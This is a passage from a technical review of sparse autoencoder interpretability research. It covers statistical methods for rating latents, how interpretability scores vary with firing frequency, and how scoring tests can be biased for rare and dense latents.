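They took dictionaries of both kinds from three places in each of five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. For Pythia, five raters each scored one latent from every dictionary, for a total of 150. For Gemma, seven raters did the same, except that one scored two latents per dictionary, for a total of 192. The raters saw the latents in random order without being told which dictionary they came from, although a technical problem let them recognise the ones from Gemma's attention layers.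 They answered "No", "Maybe" or "Yes" to whether each latent was interpretable, which the researchers counted as 0, 1 and 2.

The analysis paired each gated latent with an ordinary one from the same model, layer and place, scored by the same rater. On average the gated latent scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. The interval was −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia alone and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma alone.

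Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated latents are at least comparable to ordinary ones but not definitely better. That seems right, because a 95% interval would have been wider and extended slightly below zero, but even the lower ends of these intervals make it unlikely that gated latents are much worse.

Pairing helps because scores in a pair tend to move together. A strict rater marks down both latents, and a difficult layer lowers both scores, so these effects cancel in the difference. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

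$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y_A)+\operatorname{Var}(y_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(y_A,y_B)}{n}$$

If the two variances are equal and the correlation within pairs is $r$, this is $1-r$ times the variance from the unpaired formula, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of latents needed.

In comparisons of dictionaries, the correlation is likely to be lower than that, because two dictionaries have no latents in common. The latents in a pair can share only circumstances such as their layer or rater. Two language models can answer the same question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Wang (2025) in which pairing made comparisons of models several times more powerful. In Kissane and colleagues' data, differences between layers account for roughly 6% of the variance in the labels. If that is typical, matching on layer alone would reduce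 the number of latents needed by only about 6%. Matching on the rater could reduce it more if raters differ a lot in strictness.

Balance has a second advantage, whatever the correlation. Every rater scored the same number of latents from each kind of dictionary at every layer, so a generous rater or an easy layer could not raise the scores of one kind more than another.

### Many comparisons at once

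The 5% level applies to a single test. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, so if all the layers were equally interpretable and someone tested every pair, about three pairs would appear to differ by chance. Reporting only the largest gap would make this worse, because the highest and lowest of a dozen noisy estimates are usually farther apart than the true values.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the differences a researcher reports. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every pair, including pairs the user might not have planned to report.

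Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the required sample size. To detect a difference between 80% and 70% at the strictest of Holm's thresholds for 66 pairs, a study would need about 660 latents per layer instead of 290. Choosing one or two comparisons in advance would require fewer latents.

### Several trials or ratings per latent

So far each latent has had a single yes/no label. Automated tests usually run several trials per latent, which adds a second source of chance error. In intruder detection, for example, a latent's accuracy depends partly on which passages are sampled.

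Let $x_i$ be the score that latent $i$ would average over endlessly many trials, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of a single trial around it. With $K$ trials on each of $n$ latents, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Miller gives this formula for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. Sampling more latents reduces both terms, while running more trials per latent reduces only the second, the noise within latents.

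As an example, take an average accuracy of 64%, as in Paulo and Belrose's own attempt at the intruder task, and suppose that the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 0.05 and the noise of a single trial is 0.18. A budget of 1,000 trials gives very different precision depending on how the researchers spread it:

| Latents | Trials per latent | Standard error (percentage points) |
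|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.2 |

Even endless trials on the same 20 latents would only bring the last figure down to 5.0.

In practice, each new latent takes some work to set up, such as collecting passages or writing an explanation. If that takes as much work as $c$ trials, the most efficient number of trials per latent is $\sqrt{c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/\operatorname{Var}(x)}$. In this example, that is about six trials for $c = 10$.

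Estimating the share of latents above a cutoff is harder than estimating the average, because the noise in each latent's score no longer averages out. With 10 trials, a latent with a true accuracy of 70% has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% and passing a cutoff set there. With 100 trials, the chance is about 2%. Rating more latents with 10 trials each would not remove this error, so a study that reports a share needs more trials per latent than one that reports an average.

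It is also a mistake to treat several ratings of one latent as if they came from different latents. Suppose each of $n$ latents supplies $m$ ratings, and two ratings of the same latent have correlation $\rho$. The true variance of the average is then larger than the simple formula implies by a factor known as the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent latents with one rating each that would give an equally precise estimate. Thirty latents with ten ratings each make 300 ratings, but if $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 55.

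Adam Jermyn made 412 ratings of 162 latents and neurons. The effective sample size is 412 if ratings of the same unit are unrelated, about 230 if their correlation is 0.5, and 162 if they always agree. The correlation seems likely to be fairly high, because he judged all of a unit's intervals against the same hypothesis.

The effect can be large in real evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors reported for typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

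The simplest remedy is to average each latent's ratings and calculate the standard error from those averages. Researchers who use the bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the data, should resample whole latents. Neither remedy works well with very few latents. In simulations with small groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

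### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for the chance involved in choosing the sample, not for raters' mistakes. Kissane and colleagues expected their raters to make errors in both directions, by accepting latents that have several meanings and by missing abstract patterns. These errors may not cancel out. If raters accept 95% of the interpretable latents and 40% of the others, they will report about 80% for a dictionary whose true share is 73%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct this bias.

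The interval also leaves out excluded latents, such as the dead ones that Kissane and colleagues omitted from the denominator. Suppose 24 of 30 sampled latents are interpretable and a tenth of the dictionary was excluded. The range widens from 61%–92% to 55%–93% if we count the excluded latents as uninterpretable for the lower limit and as interpretable for the upper limit.

The formulas also assume the latents were drawn at random. Their only inputs are $n$ and $k$, so 24 successes among 30 hand-picked latents produce the same interval as 24 among 30 random ones, but the interval from the hand-picked latents isn't a valid estimate for the whole dictionary.

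Even a random sample can easily miss a small group of latents. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the dictionary, a random sample of $n$ latents has a probability of about $(1-g)^n$ of including none of the group. The made-up dictionary of 100,000 latents had 100 dense ones, which produced 40% of all firings. A random sample of 30 would miss all of them 97% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so 90% of the time. A sample would need about 3,000 latents to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

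## How does interpretability change from rare latents to frequent ones?

Small random samples usually contain no dense latents. If dense latents are less interpretable than the rest, this distorts an estimate of the share of firings that come from interpretable latents. The evidence suggests that dense latents are less interpretable, and that scores fall as firing frequency rises over a much wider range than dense latents cover. This trend does not seem to hold for the rarest latents, because some dictionaries contain a large group that almost never fire and seem to have no meaning.

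### The frequent end

The most direct evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who trained several kinds of SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of a Google model. Each dictionary has about 131,000 latents. For each latent they scored, a language model wrote an explanation based on passages where the latent fires at various strengths and passages where it doesn't fire. From this explanation, the model then estimated the latent's highest activation in each passage of a new set. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true activations, which is 1 if the estimates put the passages in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

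Smith and colleagues then grouped the latents by firing frequency for standard JumpReLU dictionaries and one variant, at several levels of sparsity. Scores fell as frequency rose at every level. The text of their write-up doesn't give the size of the decline or the number of latents in each group, so it supports a general decline but no particular slope.

Dense latents alone probably can't explain a decline across the whole range, because a dictionary can't have many of them. Each one adds more than 0.1 to L0, so a dictionary with an L0 of 100 has fewer than 1,000. If each frequency group holds a tenth of the 131,000 latents, dense latents make up less than 8% of the most frequent group, and the other groups contain none.

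Other studies also report poor interpretability among the most frequent latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, report that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes such latents as "seemingly uninterpretable". The most frequent latents in Quirke and colleagues' binary transcoders also tended to score badly. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band of a dictionary for a protein model.

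A dense latent with a low score may still be meaningful. Sun and colleagues classify some dense latents as tracking a token's position, and a rater could easily miss that pattern in short passages.

### Frequent latents that stay interpretable

The variant that Smith and colleagues tested changes the training penalty. An ordinary L0 penalty puts no special pressure on latents that fire very often. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

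$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $f_0$ is the frequency at which the extra term equals the ordinary one. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 1% larger than the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and four times as large for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens.

This removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Scores in the new dictionaries still tended to fall with frequency, but at every sparsity level some latents were both frequent and interpretable. How steeply scores fall with frequency seems to depend on training.

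This comparison could mislead for two reasons. The new penalty removes the most extreme latents, so the top frequency group in a new dictionary probably fires less often than the top group in a standard one. Training might also have replaced one uninterpretable latent with several that fire less often, as Smith and colleagues point out, which would move the problem to lower frequencies without reducing it. With $f_0 = 0.1$, splitting a latent that fires on 30% of tokens into three that each fire on a separate 10% would halve the penalty, even if all three were as hard to interpret as the original.

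### The ultralow-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of how often latents fire for many of their dictionaries, all trained on a one-layer language model. Many of the histograms have two peaks. In one example, the peaks are at about one token in 10 million and about one in 100,000. The team called the more frequent group the "high density cluster", although its latents still fire very rarely. They had the impression that almost all the latents in this cluster were interpretable, unlike those in the rarer group, but they did not report interpretability scores for either group.

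More of these latents died when they trained for longer, which fits their suspicion that the lower group is a by-product of training. The two groups overlap in frequency in some dictionaries, especially wide ones trained with a strong sparsity penalty, but other properties still separate them. One is the encoder's bias, a constant that makes a latent more or less likely to fire. Another is the dot product of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, which shows how well the direction that triggers the latent matches the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

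In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on the MLP layer of another one-layer model, using 2 billion tokens, and found a much larger cluster of rare latents. About 60% of the latents, or 9,800, fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, so on average fewer than one of them fired per token. They seemed uninterpretable. With them, the dictionary recovered 92% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and removing them reduced this only to 91%.

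Almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder direction. Nanda measured the cosine similarity between each one and the group's average direction (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), and it was above 0.95 for 97.5% of them. On one input, 95% of the group fired. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

This affects estimates because the cluster can make up most of the latents counted. Of the first eight latents that Nanda inspected outside the cluster, six seemed interpretable (75%, with a Wilson interval of 41% to 93%). If none of the latents in the cluster is interpretable, the estimate for the whole dictionary falls to 30%. Most of the difference comes from thousands of near-copies of one encoder direction.

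#### Are these latents still dying?

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the cluster consists of latents that are gradually dying. When a latent fires, the sparsity penalty pushes its encoder towards firing less. Training adjusts a latent's weights only when it fires, so this process slows down as the latent gets rarer. If there is one encoder direction that almost no input triggers, all the dying latents should move towards it. The decoders have no such shared direction to move towards, which would explain why their directions differ.

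This account also fits two of Nanda's other experiments. He trained a second dictionary from a different random starting point, and its cluster had nearly the same average direction as the first (a similarity of 0.96), as we would expect if the direction depends on the language model's activations. When he prevented latents from using that direction, training produced a new cluster with a different shared direction. This is consistent with the account because there could easily be more than one direction that almost no input triggers.

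Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Dying latents should fire less and less often as training continues, but Nanda saw many of these latents become more frequent late in training, going from below one token in 100,000 to between one in 32,000 and one in 10,000. The commenter also expected dying latents to have unusually negative biases but did not find them in Nanda's dictionary. Nanda called the explanation "pretty persuasive", though he remained puzzled by the cluster.

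The size of the ultralow cluster depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. The cluster made up 7% of Anthropic's 4,096-latent dictionary and 60% of Nanda's. Nanda thought his simpler way of resetting inactive latents might explain the gap. When he later trained dictionaries on a two-layer model, using the MLP layer's output instead of its internal activations, he got some dead latents but few ultralow ones.

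### Latents that are rare because their concept is rare

Other latents, such as the Arabic one described earlier, fire rarely because what they represent seldom appears in the text. Arabic is so scarce in the training text that the latent can't fire on more than about 0.16% of all tokens, but it could fire on most of the tokens in a page of Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues found that wider dictionaries kept adding rarer latents, which they took as a sign that there was more to find in the language model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that training on broad text uses up a dictionary's limited space on common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using 195,000 clinical question-and-answer examples. They report that these dictionaries explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations and had more interpretable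 latents. A medical concept that is rare on the web is common in clinical text, so its rarity in a general dataset is weak evidence of how hard it is to understand.

If a rare latent's few examples suggest a concept, researchers can therefore test it by running the model on text where that concept is common. The latent should fire much more often there if it represents the concept, but there is no reason to expect an increase if it is only a leftover from training.

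Checking for shared encoder directions, or comparing encoder and decoder vectors, is more likely to remove only the leftovers than a fixed frequency cutoff is. Nanda's cutoff of one token in 10,000 separated two clear groups in his own dictionary. In Anthropic's example, though, the upper peak is at about one in 100,000, so the same cutoff would remove many of the latents that the researchers found interpretable.

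A latent can also be rare because it misses many instances of its concept. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it fires on text similar to the text that activates it. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and its latent fires on a tenth of those tokens and no others, the latent fires on one token in 100,000. A rater could still find it perfectly interpretable, because every passage it fires on fits the concept.

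Measurements suggest that differences in sensitivity explain only a small part of the variation in frequency. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports an average sensitivity of 0.650 for rare latents and 0.998 for common ones in TopK dictionaries of 3,072 latents for GPT-2. That difference would change a latent's frequency by a factor of about 1.5, while frequencies within a dictionary can differ by a factor of a million.

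### Firing often and firing strongly

Studies that plot scores against activation strength don't show how interpretability changes with frequency, because a rare latent can fire weakly and a frequent one can fire strongly. Strength varies between the firings of a single latent, while frequency is a property of the latent as a whole.

Paulo and Belrose broke down their intruder scores by how strongly a latent activates rather than how often. Their main dictionaries have about 32,000 latents each and cover the MLP outputs of layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They divided each latent's activations into tenths, from weakest to strongest, and took all four activating passages in a trial from the same tenth. Human accuracy averaged 78% on the strongest activations, compared with 64% overall. Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 1,800 latents, also did better on strong activations.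 Accuracy was well above chance on the weakest activations too.

This shows that a latent's meaning is usually clearest when the latent fires strongly, but not whether rare latents are easier to understand than frequent ones.

### Does interpretability peak in the middle?

In dictionaries with many training leftovers, interpretability probably peaks at middle frequencies, because the leftovers lower the average among rare latents and scores also fall towards the frequent end. In a dictionary without leftovers, interpretability could decline steadily from rare latents to frequent ones. No single study described here measures the whole range with one scoring method, so this account combines results from different models.

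An invented example shows how leftovers can create the peak. Two dictionaries have the same share of interpretable latents among their genuine ones in every band, but only dictionary A has leftovers, and none of them are interpretable.

| Firing frequency | Interpretable share of genuine latents | Leftovers in A | Interpretable share in A | Interpretable share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |
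| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 60% | 34% | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 76% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 65% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Above 1 in 10 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The share peaks in the third band in A but falls steadily in B. An overall correlation between score and frequency would be misleading for A because the rise and fall partly cancel out.

There is especially little evidence on very rare latents, partly because they are hard to score. An intruder test that uses four different passages from each decile of a latent's activations needs at least 40 firings. A latent at Anthropic's lower peak fires on one token in 10 million, so collecting 40 firings would take about 400 million tokens of text. It is also unclear how rare the rarest latents that Smith and colleagues scored are.

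Filtering can remove rare latents even from a large study. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, drew 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They kept only the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and fired reliably on shortened versions of those examples. Among these, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06) and a modest one with an automated interpretability score (0.24). Those two figures are compatible with almost any correlation between interpretability and frequency, from about −0.98 to 0.95. Plotting the interpretability scores against frequency would show how the two are related among the latents that passed the filter.

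Small samples also make it hard to compare frequency bands. If a study spreads 100 latents evenly over ten bands, each band has ten, so an estimate of 80% for one band has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 latents per band, or about 2,900 for all ten.

Paulo and Belrose propose a scoring method that needs less compute and could make studies of that size practical. *Example embedding scoring* uses a small model to turn each passage into a vector, then tests whether passages that activate a latent are closer to each other than to passages that do not. It needs no written explanation and no large language model. On 105 latents, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder scores, about the same as the 0.75 for a large language model doing the intruder task. Paulo and Belrose had to fine-tune the small model first, because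 the original version agreed much less well with people. They used about 300 latents that already scored well on fuzzing and detection, so researchers would need to check that the method also works on very rare and very frequent latents before using it to draw the curve.

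## Are frequent latents harder to understand, or only harder to score?

A frequent latent can get a low score because it has no clear meaning or because the scoring test can't detect its meaning. The score alone doesn't show which, so the decline in scores with frequency could come partly from the dictionary and partly from the test.

### Why training produces frequent latents

An L0 penalty controls the mean firing frequency of the latents but not the spread around it. Every firing of any latent adds the same amount $\lambda$ to the training loss, so training favors firing on any token where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$. If the language model's activations vary a lot along some direction on most tokens, a latent for that direction lowers the loss by firing on most tokens, so it becomes dense. Smith and colleagues note that much the same is true of TopK autoencoders,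 which fix the number of latents per token but do not limit how often any one latent fires.

An L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so latents that fire often and strongly add more to the loss. Gated SAEs use this kind of penalty and have fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens than JumpReLU or TopK SAEs do. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the JumpReLU developers guessed that switching to L1 would remove the high-frequency latents, but the team had not checked.

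The quadratic penalty described earlier works by making extra firings more expensive for latents that already fire a lot. The cost of slightly raising a latent's frequency is

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{2f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

With $f_0 = 0.1$, this is $1.02\lambda$ for a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 and $7\lambda$ for one that fires on 30% of tokens. Smith and colleagues also considered penalising only the squares of the frequencies. If $\bar f$ is the mean frequency, the sum of squares equals $M(\bar f^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f))$, so for a given mean the penalty would minimise the variance. A rare latent's firings would add almost nothing to the penalty, and the frequencies would bunch around the mean, leaving few rare or frequent latents.

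The penalty they chose left the rest of the frequency histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than before but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. The dictionary evidently didn't need most of its high-frequency latents, though it may still have needed the information they carried. Smith and colleagues worried that training had merely split these latents into rarer ones, and suspected that Gated SAEs might do the same. One way to check would be to look for groups of new latents that point in similar directions to a removed latent and together fire on the tokens it fired on.

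A reader of their write-up suggested that frequent latents might be the axes of a subspace that the language model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. The team agreed that something like this was plausible.

### Do dense latents carry information?

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are just a by-product of training. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then deleted that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number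 of dense latents.

This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the language model, but it doesn't show that each one has its own meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace stays much the same when training starts from a different random seed, while the individual latents change. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense latents are often active together, so many different sets of axes can reconstruct the same subspace. A single dense latent could therefore mix several meaningful quantities, in which case a rater who finds it confusing would be right about that latent.

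Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from a middle value. Each latent covers half the scale, and someone who looks at only one sees a large, mixed collection of passages.

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and proposed six classes:

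| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current text, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of successful changes when steering the model's output |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate the model's uncertainty | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector in the ten output directions with the least effect |
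| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

(The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

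At layer 25, the last layer, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. Across all layers, the six classes account for less than half of them.

Even that may overstate how many are understood, because some of the cutoffs are lenient. A latent that mixed six independent quantities in equal parts would have a correlation of about 0.41 with each, which is enough to count as a position latent if one of the six were position. Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on the model's uncertainty when the researchers removed them, so their function is still unknown. Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense latent is meaningful, and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparser features.

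### What a short passage leaves out

Most of the tests in the table use information that standard scoring procedures don't provide. Paulo and colleagues show the explaining model passages of 32 tokens and expect this to work poorly for latents active over longer stretches. Suppose a latent fires throughout the second half of every 1,024-token context. The rule is simple, but a 32-token passage doesn't show where in the context it came from. The explaining model would probably suggest a topic or a type of word, and the resulting score would be close to chance.

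Uncertainty is also hard to recognize from a passage. The model's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. It is low after "The capital of France is" and high after "She opened the door and saw a". Phrases with the same entropy don't share a subject, so a list of examples looks random. Looking at the tokens that a latent promotes would reveal an alphabet latent immediately, but it helps less with nullspace latents, which typically promote obscure tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

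Context-binding latents are a problem for any test that combines examples from different texts. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain one of these latents from five examples in the same text, the model gave specific answers such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When the examples came from different texts, it gave answers such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

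A steering experiment supports the specific answers. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent in an opposite-facing pair, and a second language model judged which latent's examples the new output resembled. For eleven pairs, 2% to 5% of the outputs were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the latents track whatever the text is currently about. Sun and colleagues caution that explanations of any latent can fit a single text too closely, and that they can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has managed to state.

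Paulo and colleagues found a similar gap for latents of any frequency. One of their latents makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score is only 0.6. In a sample of latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effect on the output.

Dense latents are also difficult to score by detection because it needs passages where the latent doesn't fire. If a latent fired independently on 10% of tokens, only 3% of 32-token passages would contain no firing. At 30%, only about one passage in 90,000 would. Real firings cluster, so passages without any are more common than this, but they can still be an unusual sample of text.

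### Balanced tests and rare latents

Paulo and colleagues score each latent on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it doesn't. In ordinary text the two kinds are far from balanced. Let $\pi$ be the share of passages in which the latent fires, $r$ the share of those that the explanation correctly identifies (its *recall*), and $\phi$ the share of other passages that it wrongly identifies (its *false-positive rate*). The score on a balanced set is $(r + 1 - \phi)/2$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$. The explanation's *precision* on ordinary text, meaning the share of the passages it picks out in which the latent really fires, does depend on it:

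$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \phi(1-\pi)}$$

An explanation with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% scores 95% on a balanced set. If the latent fires in 0.01% of passages, it fires in 100 out of a million. The explanation correctly flags 95 of those but also wrongly flags 49,995 others, so its precision is 0.2%. If the latent fires in 10% of passages, the explanation correctly flags 95,000 and wrongly flags 45,000, for a precision of 68%.

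The calculation also works in the other direction. Suppose an explanation covers every passage in which the latent fires and an equal number in which it doesn't, so its precision is always 50%. Its balanced score then falls as the latent becomes more frequent:

| Share of passages in which the latent fires | Precision of an explanation that scores 95% | Balanced score of an explanation that is twice too broad |
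|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 68% | 94% |
| 30% | 89% | 79% |

Every explanation in the last column is too broad by the same factor, yet the scores fall by 21 points from top to bottom. An explanation of a rare latent can be much too broad and lose almost no points. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of the tight end, a position in American football, in 0.01% of passages, and the explanation is "American football". If football appears in 0.5% of passages, the explanation is fifty times too broad but still scores 99.75%, because football passages are rare among the non-activating examples. Choosing non-activating examples that resemble the activating passages would make the test harder, and Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples needs work.

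The frequencies in the table are shares of passages, which are higher than shares of tokens. A latent that fires on 0.3% of tokens appears in about 9% of 32-token passages if its firings are independent. The artificial decline can therefore start at frequencies well below the usual cutoff for dense latents, but it is negligible for latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 3,000.

Smith and colleagues measured the decline with a rank correlation between estimated and true activations, so the percentages in the table don't apply directly to their result. But their score still depends heavily on telling activating passages from the others. If half the passages activate a latent, an explanation that separates the two halves perfectly but gives no information about activation strength gets a correlation of about 0.93. An overly broad explanation would get the same advantage for a rare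 latent.

Testing on passages at their natural rates would not solve the problem if the score were plain accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, as the share of sequences for which a language model correctly predicts whether the latent fires. On a natural sample, always predicting "no" would be 99.99% accurate for a latent that fires in 0.01% of sequences and 90% accurate for one that fires in 10%. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which predicts latents from a vector representing the whole text, reports results separately for each frequency band because the accuracy of guessing and the number of positive examples both depend on frequency.

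### When there are too few examples

A hundred non-activating passages are too few to check an explanation of a rare latent. Even if the explanation produces no false positives on them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). For a latent that fires in 0.01% of passages, if the false-positive rate were 3% and recall were 95%, precision would be only 0.3%. Confirming that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 non-activating passages with no false positives.

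Rare latents also have few activating passages. A recall of 95% measured on ten passages has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This noise should largely average out over many rare latents, but excluding latents with too few examples can shift the average. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* drops latents with fewer than ten activations in the test set. If the latents that fail such a cutoff are mostly uninterpretable leftovers from training, the remaining rare latents will score better than rare latents in general.

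### High scores from untrained models

A latent can also score highly for a reason that has little to do with what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In some versions they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another version was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that tokens had no consistent representation.

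They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control was close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. A sample of 100 latents could miss a modest difference, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. Even so, a high average score doesn't require a trained language model.

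Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they fixed the latents' directions or activation patterns at random values, or kept the directions close to random ones, and trained the rest of the SAE. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Heap and colleagues examined which kinds of latents scored highly by measuring, again with entropy, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Latents from randomised models tended to have lower entropy than those from trained models, and latents with lower entropy scored better. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents fired on many different tokens and still scored well. Heap and colleagues conclude that the latents differ in how abstract they are, which average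 scores don't show. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Latents that respond to a single token could contribute to the decline with frequency, because they can't fire more often than the token occurs. No word makes up 10% of English text, so none of these latents can be dense. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that about two thirds of them respond to tokens between the 1,000th and 10,000th most common. By a common rule of thumb, the word of rank $r$ makes up about $0.1/r$ of a text, so these tokens would each occur between once in 10,000 tokens and once in 100,000. By comparison, the average latent in Paulo and Belrose's Gemma dictionary fires about once in 575 tokens.

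In trained models, though, latents that respond to just one word seem to be rare. Cho and colleagues counted a latent if its strongest activation was well above the next strongest, at least 60% of its top 20 tokens were forms of the same word, and that word was complete. In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents met these conditions, 91% of them in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divide by the 24,576 latents in one layer. The share of all 294,912 latents in the 12 layers is 0.12%. With the loosest conditions they tried, which also allowed word fragments, the share rises to 2.4%. Groups this small can't explain a broad decline in the middle or late layers. Latents that respond to a handful of related tokens may be much more common, and they would have some of the same advantage.

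### How much of the decline could come from the test?

The test could account for much of the decline in scores among latents that fire on more than a few tokens in 1,000. In that range, a balanced test gives lower scores to equally good explanations, and for dense latents, short passages don't show position, entropy or the current topic. Some latents remained both frequent and interpretable under the new penalty that Smith and colleagues tried, so high frequency doesn't guarantee a low score. Some of the difficulty in understanding dense latents is probably real, though, because their individual directions change between training runs.

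Neither problem has much effect on latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 3,000. If scores among these latents still fall as frequency rises, the more likely causes are that latents with few examples were excluded and that latents tied to a few tokens are simple. Latents tied to a few tokens really are easier to understand, but that doesn't mean the rarer latents describe the language model better. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where the true features were known and each was active between about 0.0003% and 6% of the time, all four kinds of SAE recovered mainly the most frequent features.

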